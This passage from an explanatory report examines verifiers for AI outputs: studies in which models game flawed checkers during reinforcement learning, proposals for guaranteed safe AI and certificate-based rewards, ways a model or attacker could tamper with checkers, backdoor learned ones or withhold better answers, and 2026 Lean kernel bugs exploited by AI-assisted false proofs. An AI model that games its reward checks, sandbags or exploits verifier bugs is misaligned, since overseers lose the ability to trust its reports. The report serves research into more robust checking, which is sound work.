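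| Keyword that went with imitation computer code | 0.6% |

In the middle case, the model learned to include the keyword and still did much of the arithmetic, but it soon got full reward on almost every attempt and stopped improving. In the last case, training made it worse at arithmetic because it learned to write code it could not run and invent the output.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and training sometimes collapsed even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Rejecting correct answers usually did less harm than accepting wrong ones. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and a model trained with it learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

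### Models that list the answers

Egashira and colleagues invented their blind spots, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind of flaw a developer could easily overlook. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find the rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the model's answer gives each listed train the right label, so a list of the eastbound trains passes even though it contains no rule.

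A stricter checker renames the trains and cars before it tests the rule. The red-car rule still works, but a list of the old names fails.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with each checker. With the weaker checker, the reward kept rising after about step 250 but the score on the stricter test levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The runs were otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that the weaker checker caused the gap.

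They also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles. On the 250 hardest, GPT-5 nano passed the weaker check 184 times by listing trains, while the larger GPT-5 did so once. GPT-5 mini never did this at its lowest reasoning effort but did it on more than 80 of the 1,000 puzzles at its highest. Extra computation seems to help models find shortcuts as well as rules.

Only models that Helff and colleagues class as trained with verifiable rewards took the shortcut. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to such models, but some models trained this way didn't take it, including two versions of Olmo 3. Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, took it 13 times, so the amount of training may matter as well as the method. The classification of OpenAI's models is based on presumed training methods.

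### Lenient and strict checkers

In most of these experiments the checker gives only a pass or a fail, but the same problem arises when it scores an explanation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which security software allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, and a model has to name the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features mattered in each case and compute the explanation's true score exactly. The score drops for both missing and irrelevant features.

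They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the exact checker and with seven kinds of weakened checker. The table gives the model's true scores after training with some of these checkers, with two figures where they did two runs.

| Checker used in training | True score |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.731 |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
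| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Lacks one of the software's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |

The checker that did not penalize irrelevant features gave the first model a score of 0.940, when its true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to name seven or eight features, including in one case where only three mattered. The checker that looked only at the decision passed almost every answer from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

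Random errors of 15% were about as harmful here as ignoring irrelevant features. The errors applied separately to each of ten features, so they disturbed about 80% of the explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). This result need not contradict Plesner and colleagues, because interpreting an error rate requires knowing whether it applies to each feature or to each explanation.

The checker that lacked a rule did no measurable harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure how often a checker ranks the worse of two explanations higher. At the same rate of these errors, and after adjusting for training steps from which the model learned nothing, checkers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that scored too harshly. A generous checker can reward a bad habit that the model can learn, while a harsh one mostly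 withholds reward from good work.

When they repeated the experiment with different software and models, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The checker that ignored irrelevant features lowered the true score in all ten new runs, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

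### Why some blind spots do little harm

A permanent blind spot doesn't always damage training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred generated ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the one trained with the generated tests, and the study's upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points. Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. About 48% had real bugs, and the rest failed because of quirks in the generated tests.

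Li and colleagues suggest a reason that blind spots differ so much. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every question. When it was the same for all 64, the share after training was 16% on average, though runs varied widely.

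The questions affect each other because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If one question rewards a wrong answer and the other 63 reject it, the rejections make that answer less likely on every question. If all 64 reward it, there are no rejections to counter the reward. This would explain why listing the trains, which works on every puzzle, spread, while the bugs in Zhang's experiment, which were mostly peculiar to one task, did not. Li and colleagues offer the idea only as a hypothesis, and their model had about 100,000 parameters, so the idea needs testing on larger models.

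### Testing the checker before training

Developers can look for a checker's blind spots before they spend money on training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates many kinds of wrong answers and counts how many a checker accepts. A deliberately lax mathematics checker, which took the first number it found as the answer, accepted 83% of these wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and reading numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. The zero applies only to the cases Ray generated.

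Stricter checkers can also reject good answers. In another of Ray's tests, an existing checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and a stricter one accepted none. Both accepted all 40 right answers. But the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for the existing one, so it might reject right answers in formats that the test didn't include.

Testing the checker on the model's own answers is more informative than counting errors on invented ones. Before training, Zhang collected 16 programs per task from the model and noted which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The results predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. Li and colleagues found that two repairs that removed the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies 38 points apart. They recommend fixing the mistakes that the model repeats across questions.

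Sometimes a reliable checker exists but takes too many resources to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, which was enough for a stalled model to keep improving. Preventing a complete collapse required a reliable check every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded, alongside correct working.

None of these remedies has been tested much. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried defences against learnable blind spots during training. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the results may partly reflect how Qwen models behave.

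### Rewarding only claims that come with certificates

Some rewards fail because they credit claims that the checker can't confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ask models whether a program has a bug. A model that answers "buggy" must give an input on which the program fails, and the checker can test that input. There is no comparable evidence a model can give for "correct", so it is rewarded for the claim alone.

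Suppose the answer "correct" always gets a reward of 1, a working counterexample gets 1.2, and the model finds one in 73.5% of its attempts. On a buggy program, looking for the bug gives an average reward of 0.88, so training favours the false claim that the program is correct. To reverse this, the reward for a counterexample would have to exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36. In general, if the reward is b for the unsupported claim and r for the certificate, and the model succeeds with probability p, the break-even point is pr = b.

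Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When pr/b was above 1, no run ended with the model making the unsupported claim nearly every time. Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered, because the model got better at producing certificates. On one set of logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered, while all four runs that rewarded certificates at random, with the same average reward at the start, collapsed. A simple classifier could still read the right verdict from the collapsed models' internal activity on these puzzles, so training had changed their answers without erasing that information.

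A simpler remedy is to set b to zero and reward only claims that come with valid certificates. The logic puzzles allow this because either verdict can be certified. A proof shows that a statement follows from the given facts, and a complete list of what follows shows that it doesn't if the list omits it. With this reward, models gave the right verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the statements that didn't follow.

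The same rule would not work for code if the only certificates were counterexamples, because no answer about a correct program could earn a reward. Even a reward that merely favoured counterexamples too strongly (pr/b = 3) reduced the share of correct programs that two models recognised as correct, from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52%. A machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification could serve as the certificate for correct programs, but the model would first have to find such proofs often enough to learn from them.

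## Aiming for checkable output or for the most capable system

A developer who rewards only certified claims gives up some correct answers so that users will accept fewer wrong ones. For a random task x, with answer y and certificate w, the developer can choose between two goals:

- Capability: maximise Pr[y is correct].
- Checkable output: maximise Pr[y is correct and the checker accepts (x, y, w)], while keeping Pr[y is wrong and the checker accepts (x, y, w)] at or below a limit δ.

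The choice affects when a system should abstain. If only capability counts, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so the system should always guess. Suppose it is 60% sure that a program has no bugs but cannot prove it. Guessing adds 0.6 to its expected score. If the goal is checkable output, a sound checker would reject the unproved answer, so guessing would not raise its score. With a fallible checker, a wrong guess might pass and use up part of δ.

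The choice of aim also affects the form of the output. If asked for a sorting program, a system built for capability might write intricate code that is fast and almost certainly right. A system built for checkable output would do better to write plainer code that it can prove correct. Its developer would also start with tasks that have good checkers, such as scheduling, and leave tasks that lack them, such as choosing between research proposals, to people.

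### A comparison on 1,000 tasks

Suppose system A answers every task, while system B delivers only the answers that its checker accepts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers delivered | 950 | 700 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 50 | 3 |
| Tasks referred back to the user | 0 | 297 |

B's checker accepts all 700 right answers and catches 297 of the 300 wrong ones. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an undetected error subtracts c, and a referral scores 0. A then scores 950 − 50c and B scores 700 − 3c, so B scores higher when c is above about 5.3. For example, A scores 800 and B scores 691 when c is 3, but A scores 450 and B scores 670 when c is 10.

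Referrals usually cost something, because somebody has to do the work or go without it. If each costs r, B is better when

c > (250 + 297r) / 47.

The threshold rises to about 8.5 when r is 0.5 and to 11.6 when r is 1. It can also fall. If a person can do each referred task correctly for 0.1, each referral produces a net gain of 0.9, and B is worth more than A even if errors cause no loss.

When some errors do more harm than others, a user can do better with both systems than with either alone. Suppose an error subtracts 1 from the total on half of the tasks and 20 on the other half, referrals subtract nothing, and all of A's errors fall among the tasks that B refers back. If the results are spread evenly over both halves, A's total is 425 and B's is about 669. Using A's unchecked answers for the referred tasks where an error subtracts only 1 raises B's total to about 767. This works only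 if the user knows which answers have passed a check.

### Deploying programs instead of models

Kim and Lee's translator serves both goals by adding an explanation to a capable solver's answer. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, would not deploy the solver. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he proposes using the strongest neural networks to discover algorithms, then having them write those algorithms as formally verified software. People would run the software and leave the networks in the laboratory.

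An earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, describes a small example:

1. A neural network learns to add numbers.
2. An automated tool studies the network and writes a Python program that uses the same algorithm.
3. A proof in Dafny establishes that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

Tegmark says 300 lines of Python are enough to check such a proof. The vericoding scores reported earlier suggest that models can already write many small verified programs, but writing a program from a specification doesn't show how much of its other knowledge a model could turn into code.

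Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that it can turn into code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write down any of what they know, while people can write down a modest part. Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge that nobody can extract may keep growing. For example, a network that can turn 20% of its 10 units of knowledge into code leaves 8 units unextracted, while a stronger network that can turn half of its 100 units into code leaves 50.

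This remainder is the main problem for the proposal. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so developers who deploy only software will lose to those who deploy models. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI would remain a tool, because someone could ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry that out, and repeat. This second objection is weak against a verified sorting program, which can only sort, but it applies to the general model that wrote the program, which somebody still has to control.

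Hollander (2025) suggests a similar division of work for products too complex to prove correct, such as self-driving cars. The AI system designs a limited machine for the job and tests it in many simulated situations. People review the evidence and can veto the machine's use, and every new version goes through the same process. This approach covers more tasks than Tegmark's proposal but gives weaker assurance, and Hollander acknowledges that the approach still relies on the AI system to obey.

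### Guaranteed safe AI

When an AI system acts on the physical world, a checker has to consider what its actions will cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components for this. Suppose an AI system controls the gate that lets water out of a tank:

- The world model describes mathematically what each action may lead to. Here, the level rises by at most 1 metre per hour while the gate is shut, and a simple backup controller needs up to an hour to stop the rise.
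- The safety specification defines the acceptable outcomes. Here, the level must stay below 10 metres.
- The verifier proves that an action meets the specification in every case the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

When the water is at 7.5 metres, the AI system proposes keeping the gate shut for another hour. The verifier approves because the level could reach 8.5 metres and the backup could still stop it by 9.5. At 8.5 metres, the verifier rejects the same proposal because the level could reach 9.5 metres and then 10.5 before the backup stopped it. The backup takes over immediately and stops the rise by 9.5 metres. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, recommends this kind of arrangement because the verifier has to check only a short time ahead.

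The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, since the verifier checks its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a world model to often be simpler than the system it constrains, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Developers could also reuse the world model and specification for later AI systems, so each new check would take less work.

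One proposed scale ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Standardised tests are at level 2. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered.

### When the world model is wrong

The main criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that a proof can be valid for the world model while the real system fails. If heavy rain raises the water by 2 metres per hour, the proof about the tank remains valid, but the tank may overflow. Hatfield-Dodds says the approach only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world.

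Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software had no internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for roughly 20% of that risk. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

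Dickson thinks the most serious threats are much harder to model than a landing. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. The tank's model, for instance, gives an upper limit on how fast the level can rise without predicting the level itself. For a virus, the paper proposes testing each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells to check whether any could help it enter a cell. A machine that makes DNA would reject any sequence that might allow entry. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, so the check trades completeness for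 soundness.

This answers the claim that a guarantee requires simulating a whole body. But the check still needs a model of how proteins interact that never misses a dangerous case, and even according to the reply, building the full system is beyond current abilities. The check would also miss other kinds of harm, such as a virus that destroys crops. A commenter under Dickson's essay points to a more modest proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, the machine doesn't need to predict what they would do to a body.

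Developers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. Suppose the tank starts at 7.5 metres and the water rises at 2 metres per hour. A monitor that reads the level every ten minutes would measure a rise of about 0.33 metres, when the model allows at most 0.17. If the backup then took a full hour to stop the rise, the level would peak at about 9.8 metres. Hourly readings would trigger the backup too late.

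Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, because the proof cannot provide it.

They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can challenge a written assumption. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every harmful plan. The attacker's model might also consist of network weights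 that nobody can audit.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. A commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would suit, but nobody has given an estimate.

### From physical systems to secure software

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British research funding agency. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

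The programme has since changed direction. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a plan to train specialised AI systems because general models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, the current director, Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

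ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects continued, including one that interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of how supplies move. As a result of the changes, the programme will provide less evidence about whether guarantees for physical systems work. ARIA attributes the changes to faster AI progress than it expected, so they are not evidence that such guarantees are impossible.

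Secure software is a more promising place to start, because the specification can describe the program without modelling the whole world around it. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The work took too much labour to extend to large systems, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce the labour needed.

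The Signal Shot project will test this hope on Signal, a messaging app used by more than 100 million people. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, says the project aims to verify both Signal's protocol, which is its rules for encrypting and exchanging messages, and the code that implements it. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which runs the project with Signal and Lean's developers, lists proofs about abstract models of the protocol and its attackers as the first stage.

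Tegmark said in November 2025 that Signal would be the first formally verified messaging app. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, Cryspen describes the proofs it wrote with Signal, which run whenever engineers change the code and warn them if a change might make it crash. The proofs cover only the core of one new component, and the company says that verifying all of Signal's code is "still some distance away".

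### Whether checking becomes the bottleneck

Ammann says that people's ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. Suppose a piece of work takes 10 hours to produce and 2 hours to check. If AI cuts production to 6 minutes, the total falls from 12 hours to 2.1, which makes the work nearly six times as fast. Even if production were instant, the work would be only six times as fast, because the 2 hours of checking would remain. Cutting production to 6 minutes and checking to 12 minutes would make the work 40 times as fast.

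Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this problem. In their model, more computing power makes automation cheaper, while the cost of having a person check a task is

wage × time until the outcome is known / experience.

The drawback of waiting is that the checker remains responsible for errors until the outcome is known. Experience speeds up checking but also raises wages. If wages are proportional to experience raised to the power 1.5, someone with four times the experience checks in a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much an hour, so each check costs twice as much.

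Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can do and what people have the resources to check to widen. They add that automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge work. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, by Murray, reports research cited by Catalini and colleagues that found employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 16%. This finding is consistent with their argument but does not measure how well anyone can check AI's work.

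The main counterargument is that more capable AI also reduces the effort of checking. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about a programming language that took 27 working days with AI help, against an estimated five to six months without it, which suggests the work was roughly four or five times as fast. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people can oversee much more work if Lean checks the proofs and they check only the statements.

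Catalini and colleagues call the use of AI to check AI an illusion, because the two may share blind spots. This objection is good when the checker is a second language model giving its opinion, but much weaker when a kernel checks an AI-written proof. They accept that mathematical proofs and some other tasks are easy to verify.

Their definitions also make the bottleneck look more inevitable than it is. Their model counts any check a program can do, such as a software test, as production. "Verification" then covers only the checks that people must do, so human time limits it almost by definition. The important question is how much work stays in that category, and more capable models have not reduced it everywhere. Newer models write far more machine-checked proofs than older ones did, but they were no better at choosing between research proposals when the TASTE experiment was repeated.

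A company may also skip checks that it could afford if other people bear most of the harm from its errors. In the 1,000-task comparison, suppose an undetected error costs 20 in total but the company pays only a tenth of that. System A is worth 850 to the company and system B 694, so it chooses A. If we include everyone's losses, A is worth −50 and B 640. With free referrals, the company would prefer B only if it bore more than about 27% of the harm. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make companies pay for more of the damage.

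## Whether the checks can be made resistant to tampering

A company that pays for every check can still end up with wrong answers if somebody interferes with the checking. That could be an outside attacker, a supplier cutting corners, or the AI system that wrote the answers. Suppose a supplier's model writes scheduling programs and proves each one correct. There are four things to attack:

- The checker: an altered proof assistant could accept a false proof.
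- The specification: if someone deletes the rule that a room can hold only one talk at a time, a useless program could come with a valid proof.
- The model's trained habit of giving checkable answers: further training could make the model write worse proofs, or none.
- The record of which model produced an output: the supplier could run a cheaper model and charge for the better one.

### What an attacker gains by altering the model

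Altering the model does the least harm when the checker is sound and runs outside the model. Soundness doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the guarantee also holds for a retrained or stolen copy. Amit and colleagues' best model gave valid proofs for 96% of its greatest common divisors. If someone retrained it so that only 10% passed, the checker would reject nine answers in ten, but every divisor it accepted would still be right.

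The guarantee is weaker for a checker that relies on random questions, because an altered model can keep trying until a wrong answer passes. If a wrong answer has at most a 1% chance of passing one check (the soundness error), running the check five times with fresh random choices lowers that limit to one in ten billion. A million attempts would then have at most a 0.01% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

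An altered model can also do harm without making any false claim. It could fail to give an answer whenever the truth is unwelcome to the attacker, or return a schedule that is 1% cheaper after finding one that is 10% cheaper. The claim of improvement would be true, but the checker could not tell that a better schedule existed. The model could also exploit gaps in the specification. For example, if a specification covers only a program's output, a verified program might still reveal a password through its running time.

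The argument holds only if the model did not help write the specification. If it did, an attacker who altered the model could have weakened the specification too, and the checker would enforce the weakened version.

Learned checkers don't have this protection, because nobody has proved that they reject wrong answers from every prover. Their measured error rates apply only to provers like those in the tests. For example, a learned checker might pass 5% of the original prover's wrong solutions, but 60% after someone trains the prover against a copy of the checker, even though the checker itself hasn't changed. Kirchner and colleagues ran attacks of this kind, some of which beat the smaller checker in the early rounds. Keeping the checker's weights secret makes such an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker who can submit many answers can train on the verdicts.

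A learned checker is also harder to inspect for tampering, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer can reread the 26 lines of LEDA's matching checker. Someone could train the checker to accept any answer that contains a secret phrase, and ordinary tests would almost certainly never include that phrase. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal.

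### Lean's four levels of checking

Lean's kernel is a fixed checker outside the model, but an attacker can also attack the software around it. Building a Lean file runs code, because tactics are programs and a file may define new ones. This code could change other files on the user's computer. A file may also redefine notation, so that a familiar-looking statement means something else.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. It describes four increasingly strict checks.

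| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks beside the theorem | Catches gaps in this proof and honest bugs in tactics | The authors of imported files were honest and checked their own proofs |
| A list of the axioms used | Catches gaps and extra assumptions in every result the proof relies on | Those authors were honest |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that added a theorem without a check | Nobody damaged the stored files, took over the computer or changed the statement's meaning |
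| comparator | Guards against those attacks too | The statement, the sandbox, comparator itself, Lean's logic and a kernel |

The security company Trail of Bits found an example that passes the first check and fails the second. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows two blue ticks beside a proof only a few lines long, though Anthropic's real proof has 13 million lines. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and trust the result. For one function that cuts up text, the compiled code disagreed with the function's logical definition, which created a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

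The kernel was not at fault, because the proof assumed the compiler was correct. That assumption is listed as an axiom in addition to Lean's three standard ones. lean4checker and comparator can't check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

### How comparator works

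Lean's developers wrote comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs, where an entrant might gain from cheating. Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank.
2. comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the proof's code can change.
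3. It exports both files as plain data, which cannot run commands.
4. It confirms that the two statements match, together with every definition they use.
5. It rejects the proof if the proof relies on any axiom the user has not permitted.
6. The kernel checks the exported proof from the beginning. The user can also require approval from nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust.

Suppose the trusted file states that there are infinitely many primes. A submission might contain the same sentence but define "prime" as any odd number, which makes the proof easy. The fourth step would catch this, because the definitions differ.

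The user must not build the submission before running comparator, because the submission's code might alter the trusted file during the build. Comparator would then confirm a proof of the wrong theorem.

Even after all six steps, the user relies on several assumptions. Lean's logic must be consistent, and comparator's own code must work. The statement must mean what the user intended. The sandbox must be secure, which depends on the operating system and the hardware. It has a known weakness, and comparator's instructions include a workaround. The kernel must also be correct or, if the user also runs nanoda, at least one of the two must be.

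comparator protects a specification only if it is complete. Some competitions ask the solver to fill in a definition as well as a proof. For instance, a challenge might read "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if ___", in the hope that the solver will write "true" or "false". A solver could write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove the result in one line. comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge contains such blanks.

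### The kernel bugs of 2026

The assumption about the kernel was challenged most in 2026. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had described soundness bugs as rare and likely to occur where the developer had never considered the possible error and there were few tests. AI models proved good at finding such places. People working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), that bug did not affect comparator, because an attacker could exploit it only from code running in the same process as the kernel.

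Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the developers' explanation of the bug. The kernel did not check one part of certain complicated definitions, so it could accept a malformed one. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

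The bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of processing catches the malformed definition, so an attacker had to write code that passed the definition directly to the kernel. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that this attack worked even against comparator, the strictest of the four checks.

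The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used comparator with only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes a patch that closed three more ways to prove a contradiction, bringing the total to eight soundness bugs fixed in about a month. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models to look for them.

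Other kernels would have caught some of these bugs and missed others.

| Fault in the official software | How other kernels fared |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (the Collatz bug) | nanoda did not have this bug, but an older version accepted the disproof because of a different one; lean4lean shared the bug |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda rejected both false proofs built on it |
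| Faulty test for whether something is a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe lean4lean did not have the bug |
| Memory corruption on computers with at least 18 gigabytes free | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime software were unaffected |

These bugs give little reason to doubt theorems that people formalised in good faith. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) explains that the last three need a deliberately constructed input, and mathematicians don't write such inputs by accident. The bugs give more reason to doubt proofs by AI systems. If a developer rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, training could reinforce a kernel exploit as readily as a valid proof.

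The developers also added defences against bugs they had not found. The kernel now rechecks some of the rules it generates and rejects whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes. Lean also requires a newer version of its arithmetic library, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases. Finding eight bugs in a month could mean that few bugs remain in the kernel or that many do. Future searches by stronger models will show which, provided the people running them report what they find.

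### Why error rates cannot simply be multiplied

*Lean4Lean* lists three defences against kernel bugs: testing the kernel, reimplementing it independently, and proving it correct. Independent reimplementation is the most developed. A false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will usually fail in another written separately.

The programs have to actually be independent of each other. lean4lean is written in Lean rather than C++, but it shared the Collatz bug with the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that lean4lean is derived directly from that kernel and probably shares some of the same bugs.

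Two kernels that each accept one in 100 false proofs would both accept only one in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. If the failures are related, the rate could be higher, just as a confused reviewer may repeat the same mistake when checking a proof again.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers, some of them variants of each other, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. The tests include 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026, 27 of the checkers, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none of the invalid proofs, though several of them declined to judge some tests. The other nine accepted at least one.

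Different Lean proof checkers make some of the same mistakes. A checker called nanoclo accepted two invalid proofs, and another called lazylean accepted the same two plus a third. If their failures were unrelated, the expected number of shared mistakes would be 2 × 3/97, or about 0.06. Six of the nine faulty checkers accepted the same invalid proof, although two pairs among the six appear to be variants of one program. Some of Lean's rules are probably hard to implement correctly. The tests are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often an invalid proof would be accepted in ordinary use.

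Multiplying the kernels' error rates is even less appropriate when there is an attacker. Those rates describe proofs written without regard to the kernels' weaknesses, but an attacker who knows a bug in each kernel can write one proof that exploits both. The Collatz disproof did this with an expression that the official kernel failed to inspect and the older version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Each bug might have affected a tiny fraction of proofs, but the chance that a proof built around both would pass was close to 1.

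The risk from a deliberate attack depends on how likely the attacker is to know an unfixed bug in every kernel. If the chance is 10% for each of two kernels and the discoveries are unrelated, the chance for both is 1%. That is an improvement over one kernel, but a much smaller one than the one-in-10,000 figure suggests. The discoveries may also be related, since the same AI model can search both programs. A researcher had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before the report of the Lean bug. According to skybrian's extracts, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

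Additional kernels still make an attack harder, because the attacker needs another bug for each one and a single proof has to exploit all the bugs. The user has to keep every kernel up to date. Anyone who paired the faulty official kernel with the corrected nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof.

Running more kernels takes little extra time. In the arena's results, the official kernel takes the equivalent of 33.7 minutes on one processor to check Mathlib, nanoda takes 16 minutes, and nano-lean, the fastest checker, takes 63 seconds.

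Requiring every kernel to agree reduces completeness. lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 of the 150 valid ones. A user who assumes every disagreement means the submission is faulty will therefore reject some valid proofs. It is better to investigate each disagreement, at least when somebody has time.

The remaining defence in *Lean4Lean* is to prove a kernel correct. Such a proof would rule out errors like the Collatz bug, where the code didn't follow the logic it was supposed to implement. It would not show that the logic is consistent. Its guarantee would also still depend on the compiler and the chip, and the August memory bug shows that both can matter.

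### Whether checkable habits survive further training

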